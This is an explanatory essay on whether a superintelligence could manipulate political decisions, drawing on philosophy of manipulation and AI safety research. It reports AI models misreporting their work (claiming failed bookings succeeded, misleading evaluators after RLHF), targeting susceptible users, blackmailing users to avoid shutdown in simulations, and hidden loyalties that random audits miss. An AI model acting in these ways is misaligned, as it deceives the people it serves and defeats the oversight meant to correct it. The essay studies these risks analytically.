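# Could a superintelligence manipulate human political decisions?

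## What is the risk?

Political manipulation by a superintelligence is a hypothetical way AI could cause a catastrophe. A very capable AI system would steer what people collectively choose, while they kept the formal power to choose. Voters would still vote, parliaments would pass laws, and ministers would sign orders. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the concern is based partly on experiments with weaker systems and partly on argument.

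In a hypothetical case, an official in an energy ministry works for a year with an AI system that summarises reports, checks figures and drafts advice. In the early months the official looks up most of its answers, finds them correct, and so looks up fewer. Then the ministry has to decide whether software may run the national grid with no human operator on duty. The system's briefing says that a foreign regulator tested the same software for two years and found no dangerous faults, but no such test took place. The official recommends approval, and the minister signs a contract that binds the ministry for twenty years.

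The official in this story could have said no at any point, and nobody broke into a computer or threatened anyone. The false sentence worked because it followed a year of true ones. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes describes an "assistant bot" that gains trust this way. It gives good information about daily life, where its user knows the truth. The user then turns to it on questions where they don't, and lets it filter the news they read. Barnes adds that a persuader doesn't need to convince people permanently, as long as they trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wears off.

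### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and understanding people. In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressly included social skills among the fields in which such an intellect must be much smarter than the best human brains (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, 1997). A superintelligence therefore has great social skill by definition, but how far that skill could sway people is disputed, because listeners may resist even a perfect speaker. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether the system is conscious, which does not affect the argument about politics.

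A political decision is a choice that binds a group, including people who took no part in making it. Election results, laws, treaties and officials' orders are all political decisions. If an AI system persuades a minister to adopt a rule, that rule can bind people who have never used an AI system.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which misleads people or bypasses their judgment, though philosophers disagree about where it begins. Persuasion itself can't be the danger, since elections depend on it. Burtell and Woodside (2023) note in *Artificial Influence* that spending on political advertising before the 2020 US election passed $14 billion, which people don't generally regard as a takeover. They define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and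 deliberately leave intent out of the definition. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient and said so publicly, though Google had not designed LaMDA to convince anyone of that.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, with or without malice. "Goal" here can simply mean an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably pushes towards.

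An approval gate is a rule that an AI system's proposed action takes effect only after a person or group approves it. The minister's signature in the example is one, and so is a parliamentary vote on a treaty that an AI system drafted. A system that can influence what people approve can get its proposals approved without breaking the rule, so the rule may guarantee less human control than it seems to. Whether approval gates would work against such a system is one of the main questions about safeguards.

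### Five links

For manipulation of this kind to end in catastrophe, five things have to be true together.

1. There is a reason to interfere. The system's goals, its instructions or the effects of its training push it towards some political outcome. A system that is indifferent to who governs, and that nobody has told to care, gives no consistent push.
2. The system has access to people or institutions. It must reach those who decide, or those to whom they listen. Consumer chatbots already have much of this: in October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about a tenth of the world's population in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).
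3. The influence is effective. Contact has to change what people believe, want or do, and people disregard most of the messages that reach them.
4. A decision changes. A candidate who leads by twenty points can lose many supporters and still win, while one changed mind on a divided committee can settle the matter.
5. The effect is hard to reverse. A later parliament can repeal a bad law. It may be unable to undo a war, or a change to the rules by which parliaments are elected, or the transfer of the power grid to a system that nobody knows how to replace.

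The energy ministry example includes at least three of these. The system had access, the false sentence worked, and the decision changed. It is unknown whether the system produced the false sentence deliberately, since AI systems also make false statements by mistake. A twenty-year contract is costly to leave but not permanent, so the example as it stands is a policy failure that falls short of a catastrophe.

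Every link must hold, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of each link's probability given the ones before it. If each of the five links had a probability of 0.8, the whole chain would hold about 33% of the time. At 0.5 each, it would hold about 3% of the time. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why a story in which every step sounds plausible can still be unlikely as a whole.

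That should not reassure us too much, for two reasons. The probabilities of the links tend to rise together, because a system that plans very well will also be better at gaining access, choosing what to say and picking decisions where a small push is enough. The system can also make repeated attempts. If each had a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts would succeed is roughly 80%. Real attempts would not be independent, however, because the same obstacle might stop all fifty, and one exposed attempt would put people on guard against the next.

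The evidence nearly always concerns one link in the chain at a time, so a strong finding about one link doesn't reduce uncertainty about the others. Experiments in which chatbots shift political attitudes test whether AI can influence people, but not whether any system has a reason to interfere. Voting theory shows when a few changed votes change a result, but assumes that the votes have changed. Studies of people who review machine recommendations examine the moment when a person approves a decision.

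### Who or what does the steering

The false sentence in the ministry's briefing could have come about in different ways, and Altman drew the relevant distinctions in the same interview. He told his host, the economist Tyler Cowen, that most people who think about AI safety worry either about bad people using AI or about a misaligned AI that takes over on purpose. He finds it scarier that AI models could take over by accident, and he thinks this possibility gets too little attention.

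Suppose the system is misaligned and acts for itself. Its training gave it a goal that human operators on the grid would obstruct, so it plants the sentence to remove them. This version requires the most of the system, which needs a goal that extends beyond the conversation, some understanding of how a ministry works, and the ability to give honest advice for a year before acting.

A person or government could also direct the system. For example, the software's maker or a hostile state might have arranged for it to favour this contract. We don't need a theory of machine goals to explain why they would interfere, because people have always had reasons to sway governments. Barnes guessed in 2021 that the world spent tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda, but warned that she had found no reliable estimate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined that a state far ahead in AI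 might persuade other nations to disarm through a brilliantly designed advertising campaign for global unity. He doubted that there would be a cogent moral objection if the aim were to benefit everybody. Many people would disagree, but the example shows that directed influence need not look like an attack.

The manipulation may also be unintended. Altman worries that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it may subtly convince people of something without any purpose behind it. Barnes had already described a more specific mechanism, in which training a system on simple customer feedback tends to produce one that tells people what they want to hear and reinforces what they already believe. An official who hoped the grid software was safe would then receive a briefing that supported that hope. In this case the "reason to interfere" is only a training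 bias that pushes many answers the same way. Unrelated errors would not have this effect because they would largely cancel out.

Cowen was unmoved because, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman replied that he hoped Cowen was right. Barnes partly agrees with Cowen, arguing that evolution should have made people hard to sway during brief contact with strangers they have no reason to trust. Cowen's experience is relevant, but a lecture reaches many listeners for a few hours a week, while Barnes is concerned about a system that the same person consults every day. Its influence might be closer to that of an opinionated spouse.

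Defining political manipulation only by its effects would hide differences in intention that matter for choosing a remedy. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on deception by language models, notes that counting any output that leads to false beliefs as deception avoids hard questions about whether a machine can intend anything, but risks losing useful analytical tools. Better alignment would remove manipulation that a system carries out for its own ends, but it would not stop an owner with bad aims. A perfectly obedient system would, if anything, serve such an owner better. Laws against covert campaigning could deter the owner, but they give a misaligned system no particular reason to stop, and neither remedy would address a bias that no one has noticed.

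### Influence compared with force and hacking

The risk is that a superintelligence could gain power by influencing people's political decisions. The better-known picture of an AI takeover involves weapons or seized computers, which override or bypass people's will. Political influence instead changes what people choose to do. For example, a system that changes how people vote has influenced an election even if every ballot is counted correctly, whereas altering the vote count would be hacking.

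Influence has some advantages over force. People may never notice an attack. The resulting decision looks legitimate, so the police, courts and civil servants who might have resisted a coup will carry it out. A system that steers a state also doesn't need to build its own armies, factories and power stations, because the state already has them. But influence takes time and depends on many people who may not cooperate, and later elections can reverse its results.

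Bostrom treats politics as a secondary route to power. In his takeover scenario, a confined system might persuade its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection, or other people to carry out physical tasks for it. It would act openly only once secrecy was no longer useful. He allows that a system might instead gain power by hijacking political processes, but thinks this could be needlessly slow compared with building its own infrastructure from molecular-scale machines. That judgment assumes such machines can be built quickly. If they can't, existing institutions become a more attractive target. A system could also combine the two routes, since a government persuaded to weaken its defences is easier to overpower.

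### How the idea developed

Bostrom's 2014 book lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system seeking control. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Outperforming the best human speechwriter would fall well short of that. A system with this superpower could use it to win human support, escape confinement and persuade states to adopt a course of action.

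The same guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the great power humans gained from slightly better brains. Davis answered that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had not had that effect, and suggested that a supercomputer might be to humans what an elephant is to a mouse. Superhuman persuasion could still be possible, but an argument for it can't rest on intelligence alone and must also explain how the extra intelligence would change minds.

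Later writers considered systems closer to existing technology. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, asked whether AI could cause something like a takeover without being generally intelligent or acting as an agent. He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, leaving people's collective reasoning somewhat worse but not wrecked.

Barnes's 2021 report drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She imagined testing for "highly competent persuasion" by warning a person that an AI system may lie to them and show them fake videos, then letting them talk to it for as long as they like. The system passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources for at least the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that, with roughly $100 million of dedicated effort, this would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan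 strategically over long periods. She gave 30% each to the assistant bot and to a companion bot that forms an emotional bond with its user. She called the numbers "very made-up". She also judged the persuasion problem, apart from misalignment, to be perhaps ten times smaller than the standard scenarios of alignment failure, though she allowed that about a quarter of those scenarios might involve persuasion across a whole society.

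Altman's forecast was much less hedged. In a post dated 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it is superhuman at general intelligence, and warned of very strange outcomes. He didn't say how to test whether persuasion is superhuman or why it would come first. Barnes had already given an argument for that order, though she put less weight on it. She argued that a conversation lasts minutes or hours, so a developer can try many approaches and quickly measure which ones change opinions. There are also skilled humans to imitate. Carrying out a long plan in the world gives slower feedback and is harder to learn.

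The order in which AI systems become good at persuasion and long-term planning affects who would steer political decisions. If systems become extremely persuasive while they are still poor at long-term planning, the early danger comes from the people and governments that direct them, and from unintended biases. If they become good at planning first or at the same time, persuasion is one of several tools a misaligned system could use, and Barnes thought attention should then go to the system's pursuit of power in general.

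## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion?

If the system in the energy ministry invented the two-year test on purpose, nearly everyone would call that manipulation, because it lied to get its way. Most political influence is harder to classify. Campaigns stir up fear, leave out awkward facts and repeat slogans, and voters accept much of this as ordinary politics. Each of the main philosophical accounts of manipulation gets some political cases right and others wrong.

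### Three accounts of manipulation

An old account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. It would cover a party broadcast that flashed a candidate's name too briefly for viewers to notice and made them more likely to vote for that candidate, because they had no chance to weigh anything. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) warns that popular belief wildly exaggerates the power of such techniques. Taken literally, the account also excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation, such as guilt trips and exaggeration, because the target still thinks about what to do. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Many of Churchill's wartime speeches aimed to stir emotion, yet Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, finds it implausible to call them manipulative for that reason.

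The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to get someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Suppose legislators investigate a rival on corruption charges they know are baseless, hoping the investigation itself will make voters doubt him. When they say they are investigating him, the statement is true, but it leaves voters with an unfounded suspicion. Noggle's account can also distinguish Churchill's appeals to fear from a demagogue's, because fear of invasion fitted the facts in 1940.

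The view that manipulation works by inducing faulty mental states does less well with gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts to its own advantage. People often call this manipulation, though no voter has to adopt a faulty belief or change their vote. Noggle suggests that such tactics may be more like traps than tricks, and perhaps a different phenomenon. There is also a dispute about who decides that a mental state is faulty. If the manipulator's own opinion decides it, a politician who sincerely believes a baseless scare story manipulates nobody by spreading it.

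Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Suppose a social media company quietly moves unflattering stories about one candidate up the feeds of undecided voters. Even if every story is genuine and nobody acquires a false belief about the candidate, this counts as manipulation under their definition because users can't see what the company is doing.

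The view that manipulation is hidden influence has trouble with open influence that still seems manipulative. In the 1964 US presidential election, the "Daisy" advertisement showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Viewers could tell that it was meant to make them vote against him, yet writers often cite it as a classic case of manipulation. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can answer that open influence isn't manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. A voter whom the Daisy advertisement frightened into changing sides would then count as persuaded, which many people will find hard to accept.

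Even so, AI researchers often use a version of the hidden-influence account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering towards an objective that the system hides from the user. This approach is practical because researchers can apply it without first deciding which political beliefs are correct. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness only as a useful proxy, and warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

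The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen, who thinks no list of conditions will ever define manipulation. In Cohen's view, cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely, with no sharp boundary. If that is right, it may be more useful to ask which features of an influence are objectionable and whether anyone can detect them.

### Four dimensions for AI systems

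Philosophical accounts mostly assume a human manipulator who has beliefs about which reasons are good and intentions to hide, and it is unclear how much of this applies to a machine. Carroll and colleagues focus on systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it, and describe this behaviour along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Outsiders can study incentive and harm without examining the system's internal workings, and can study covertness by asking people, but intent is difficult to study in these ways.

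A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have earned it more reward in training. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot that answers questions about an election on users' ratings, and users rate it higher once they have come to share its political slant. The chatbot's answers can then increase its reward by changing voters' opinions. Researchers can trace such paths in a causal influence diagram, which maps what a system can do, what that affects and what earns reward. To do this, they need access to the training setup but not to the workings of the finished model. However, it is often unclear how to draw the diagram, and a system may never learn to use a path that exists. Researchers who looked only at the reward would also miss a model that had copied manipulative behaviour from novels in its training text.

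In this framework, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't imply that it is conscious. To apply formal definitions of intent, researchers need to know what the system expected each possible action to achieve and how much it valued the result, but language models don't store either in a form that people can easily read. Researchers can use behaviour as partial evidence instead. For example, they could tell the election chatbot that one voter ignores statistics and another distrusts personal stories. If it changed its approach to suit each voter while pushing both towards the same party, planning would be a better explanation than chance.

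Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people about this, but the answers are unreliable because most people don't know how these systems work, and a question such as "did the chatbot try to change your vote?" encourages them to say yes. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. They might know that they are talking to an AI system but not know its aim, or know its aim but not how it chose its words.

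Harm is hard to judge, even though a randomised experiment can measure how far a conversation with a chatbot moved people's opinions. Whether the change harmed them depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without the chatbot, a voter might have read a partisan newspaper. If the voter's opinions would otherwise have drifted to the left, people will disagree, probably along party lines, about whether stopping the drift was harmful.

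Counting suspicious tactics can be a poor way to judge how much a model changes people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Gemini 3 Pro at Google DeepMind. In the public policy part of the study, the model had a hidden goal of winning people's support for a policy or turning them against it. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Another language model, acting as judge, found the tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions moved people more than a set of written cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

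### A system that says only true things

The better-behaved version of Gemini still had a side to argue. A much more capable system could argue for a side even under a strict rule never to state a falsehood. For example, an undecided voter might ask it for a briefing before a national vote on whether software may run the power grid without human operators. If there are twenty relevant facts and room for five, the system has 1,860,480 possible briefings to choose from, counting different orders separately. If it can foresee how each would affect this particular voter, it can deliver the one most likely to produce a yes vote.

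A superintelligence that could predict a voter's reactions could steer the voter using only true statements. People already use true statements this way on a small scale. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. That person is guessing at the effect, whereas the superintelligence would know it in advance. In the economic model called Bayesian persuasion, true evidence can steer even a listener who reasons perfectly.

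Some experimental evidence suggests that mostly accurate arguments can mislead. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About nine in ten of these theories were false. When the model argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points. An automated fact-checker rated about 6% of the model's claims as false under that instruction, so outright errors may explain part of the rise. GPT-4o also had far less foresight than the imagined superintelligence.

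The objection to a rule that the system must never mislead anyone, even with true statements, is that nobody can obey it literally. Suppose the grid software caused three blackouts last year and human operators caused nine. A voter had guessed that the software caused one, and rightly thought it safer than people. After hearing the correct figure, the voter wrongly thinks the software is more dangerous than people. Adding the figure for human operators would correct that mistake, but might create another about whose blackouts lasted longer.

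In a strict sense, almost any informative statement makes people more confident in something false. Suppose a voter gives a 50% chance to the true claim that a company's software caused three blackouts, and a 20% chance to the unrelated, false claim that a minister owns shares in the company. The voter should then give a 10% chance to both being true. Learning that the software did cause the blackouts raises that to 20%, even though the combination is false. Nobody would call this misleading, because the combination doesn't matter to the vote. A workable rule would therefore have to forbid misleading people about things that matter, and someone would have to decide what those are. In politics, the two sides often disagree about that.

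Any briefing will leave some false impressions, but that doesn't excuse a system that picks them for their effect on a vote. A similar argument comes up over "nudges", which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. A surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, so some people conclude that deliberately picking the more effective order can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a job rival out of the door on purpose.

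### Three tests

**Would the voter accept the influence if they knew about it?** The system would have to disclose something like: "I predicted that these five facts, in this order, would make you vote yes, and I chose them for that reason." Many voters would object, so the grid briefing often fails this test. One-sided briefings pass if the recipient wants them, as a committed supporter looking for reassurance might. Influence that produces its own acceptance also passes. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but a system that can predict their answers could choose changes they will endorse. People might honestly approve a bad plan in the same way.

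Disclosure can reduce a chatbot's influence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. A brief warning that AI models may try to persuade people, and may select information to do so, cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. In one experiment, some participants were also told which way the chatbot would push them, but this had no significant further effect. The roughly half of the influence that remained may have come from good arguments that people were right to accept, or from manipulation that a warning can't stop, and the experiments don't separate the two.

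**Did the voter's beliefs become more accurate?** Researchers can measure this by quizzing people before and after. The test identifies the plane crash stories as manipulation, provided the quiz asks how dangerous flying is. But suppose the grid briefing corrects nine small misunderstandings and creates a new one, that engineers could take back control within minutes. If that belief decides the vote, the voter scores better on the quiz but has still been misled. The test also misses appeals that change what people feel or notice without changing any factual belief. And it can't assess changes in values, because there is no correct answer to how many operators' jobs a cheaper grid is worth.

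**Could the voter still have reached the opposite conclusion?** Taken literally, this test would count only something like hypnosis as manipulation. The voter was free to look elsewhere and vote no, just as the ministry official was free to reject the contract. Even if 95 out of 100 such voters would predictably vote yes, each of them could have voted no.

Under a stricter version, persuasion is legitimate only if the voter would have reached the opposite conclusion had the evidence pointed the other way. This fits Moti Gorin's view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. It is probably the best of these standards for judging the selective use of true claims, and researchers can approximate it by having a system argue for opposite conclusions with similar people. Costello and colleagues did this and found that when GPT-4o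 was free to lie, it could raise belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points and lower it by 12.9. When instructed to be accurate, it was clearly better at lowering belief, by 11.0 points, but could still raise it by 4.6.

The stricter version doesn't classify a system as manipulative if it terrifies people into a conclusion the evidence happens to support. It also seems to classify as manipulative some speakers whom most people consider legitimate, such as a barrister who will argue for whichever side pays. Courts can tolerate this because an opposing barrister picks from the same facts and answers in front of the same jury. A voter who gets all their political information from one AI system has no equivalent of the opposing barrister.

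## Why might an AI system try to steer political decisions?

An AI system will slant its advice consistently only if something rewards it for doing so. Suppose a system drafts a briefing on a proposal and scores 10 points if officials approve the proposal and 0 if they don't. A balanced briefing wins approval 40% of the time. A slanted one wins approval 70% of the time, but the system always loses 1 point for slanting. The expected score is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the balanced briefing and 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 for the slanted one, so the system does better by slanting unless slanting is penalised more heavily.

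Reviewers might catch some slanted briefings and deduct points but leave the approvals in place. The expected deduction must then exceed 2 points to make slanting a losing choice. If reviewers catch one slanted briefing in ten, they must deduct more than 20 points for each one they catch, twice the value of an approval. Slanting is also a losing choice if officials are hard to sway, because even without deductions it must raise the chance of approval by more than 10 percentage points to produce a net gain.

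The calculation is the same whether the 10 points come from the system's own long-term goal, a person directing it, or training that rewarded answers people approved of.

### A long-term goal

Governments decide whether an AI system may keep running, how much electricity and computing power its operators can buy, and who may alter it. Even a system whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems would therefore have a reason to influence these decisions. It would prove fewer theorems if parliament banned it, and more if a minister approved a larger data centre. Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to try to stay in operation and gain resources, because doing so improves their chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Philosophers now call this the instrumental convergence thesis.

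The thesis doesn't require us to know the system's goal. Suppose ten final outcomes are possible, and the system has to be running to bring about nine of them. If we know nothing about its goal, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it does best by avoiding shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a more general result. If one path leads to copies of all the outcomes another path offers, plus others, more reward functions (rules for scoring outcomes) favour the first path than the other.

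In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goal. For example, one bill might give AI developers more computing power but let inspectors alter their models, while a rival bill does the reverse. Which bill a system would favour depends on its goal. Tarsney thinks an agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so the argument is more useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do than what a system with modest influence would do.

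In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for catastrophe fail to show that AI systems would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. He adds that the standard examples of badly misdirected goals come from very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

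The bank robbery comparison is less reassuring when applied to politics. Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, and slanting a briefing is a much smaller offence than robbing a bank. Many people who would never steal slant briefings as part of their job. A system with fairly good values might therefore still slant its advice when a law affected its work, although a catastrophe would require far more than this.

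A model's answer about an imaginary situation is also weak evidence of what it would do in a real one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested models from several companies as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. In some, models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, and in later ones they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the results don't measure how often models would do such things in ordinary use. But they suggest that a model can give the right answer to a moral question and still act badly.

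### A person behind the system

If a politician or company directs the system, the motive comes from their own ambition. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a popular president might openly put AI systems throughout the executive branch and demand that they prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks that the orders are legal. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or resign. Replacing them with AI systems loyal to one person would remove that obstacle.

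An AI system could also be secretly loyal to a small group, advancing that group's interests while appearing to serve the law and the public. Forethought is most worried about the heads of AI companies. Without telling any other human, one of them could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and that generation would then pass the loyalty on to its successors.

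Forethought is mainly concerned with coups, but a hidden loyalty could also work through ordinary government business. In the energy ministry example, the software's maker might supply an assistant that gives honest advice on everything except contracts the maker is bidding for. If one answer in a thousand is about such a contract, a ministry that checks 200 answers at random has about an 82% chance of seeing none of them. If it does see one, the reviewer still has to notice that the advice is wrong.

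Researchers have built "sleeper agents", which are models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. These make secret loyalties technically credible, but they don't show that anyone has put one into a system that a government uses. Forethought's scenarios also assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and persuasion. A cruder version would require much less capable AI, since a campaign can openly instruct an existing chatbot to argue for its candidate.

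### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If people rate slanted briefings higher than balanced ones, this process will favour slanted briefings even if the model never plans anything. Researchers can test whether it produces manipulation in practice.

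In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. They repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

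The experiment also included political questions. The chatbot inferred each user's opinion from the wording of the question and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. This is closer to flattery than to steering, because the users already held those views. The smoking advice is a better analogue of political influence, because the chatbot changed people's actions to improve its ratings. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their set-up was unrealistic.

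The researchers then tested what happens when very few users reward bad behaviour. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to do harmful things. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's test scores. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

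A model can target people only if it can tell who they are. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a different small model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes, where the community had voted on whether the writer was at fault. Before this training, the model told 34% of the writers voted at fault that they were not. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of training users who wanted this reassurance raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honest criticism gave writers little protection. The figure rose by an average of 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request.

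When the model could see during training which users wanted validation, it mostly targeted those users rather than everyone. It then sided at least 96% of the time with people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. A political chatbot that remembers its users might similarly learn to slant its answers differently for each of them. A chatbot that knows nothing about its users might become more agreeable to everyone, including voters who ask for unwelcome facts.

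*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with real people instead of simulated ones. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. After the model was trained on feedback, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, although nobody had trained it to mislead.

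That result is probably the most relevant to government, because officials also approve documents under time pressure. The evaluators even had the original passage in front of them. Officials can ask a colleague or postpone the decision, which the evaluators couldn't do, but it is harder to settle whether policy advice is biased than whether a set text contains an error.

Campaigns could create the same incentive by training models to win votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and 20 simulated voters chose between pairs of statements. They trained the models on the statements that most voters preferred. The trained models won 52% to 55% of contests against their earlier versions. Disinformation rose from 5.7% of statements to about 7% in one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% in the other, even though both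 had instructions to stay truthful. The abstract reports a 22.3% rise in disinformation alongside a 4.9% gain in vote share, but the first figure is a relative increase from a small base, and the two figures come from different models. The effect is modest, and El and Zou didn't test the statements on human voters.

Training a model to persuade people on harmless topics can also make it more likely to argue for harmful claims without being asked. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about a thousand arguments on benign topics, after removing the deceptive ones. They then let it talk to simulated users without asking it to persuade anyone. It argued for 59% of the conspiracy theories in the test, up from 23% before training, and for 33% of the claims about undermining control, up from 25%. When one simulated user defended legal limits on AI, the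 trained model replied that such limits can stifle progress, whereas the original model had given a balanced answer. The researchers counted attempts to persuade and didn't measure whether those attempts would have changed anyone's mind.

User ratings have already affected commercial AI products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Early tests had suggested that users liked the new version, but the company began withdrawing it within days. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing chatbots for a live product, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers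 decided against training directly on predicted ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they rated moderate and severe cases more favourably than average. Sharma and colleagues note that these users may genuinely want to defer to the system. Either way, a developer who trained on those ratings alone would reward the behaviour.

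This is good evidence that training on approval can produce deception and flattery. It is weaker evidence of a political motive, because pleasing people mostly means agreeing with them, and people disagree with one another. The training would push consistently towards one political outcome only if the raters shared a political leaning, or if the reward depended on a particular decision, as it does in the briefing example.

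### Has any system shown a political goal?

Nobody has shown that a current AI model has a political goal of its own. Most experiments on learned manipulation used small models and incentives the researchers had set up. Developers of leading models also train them not to deceive. Semafor reported that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

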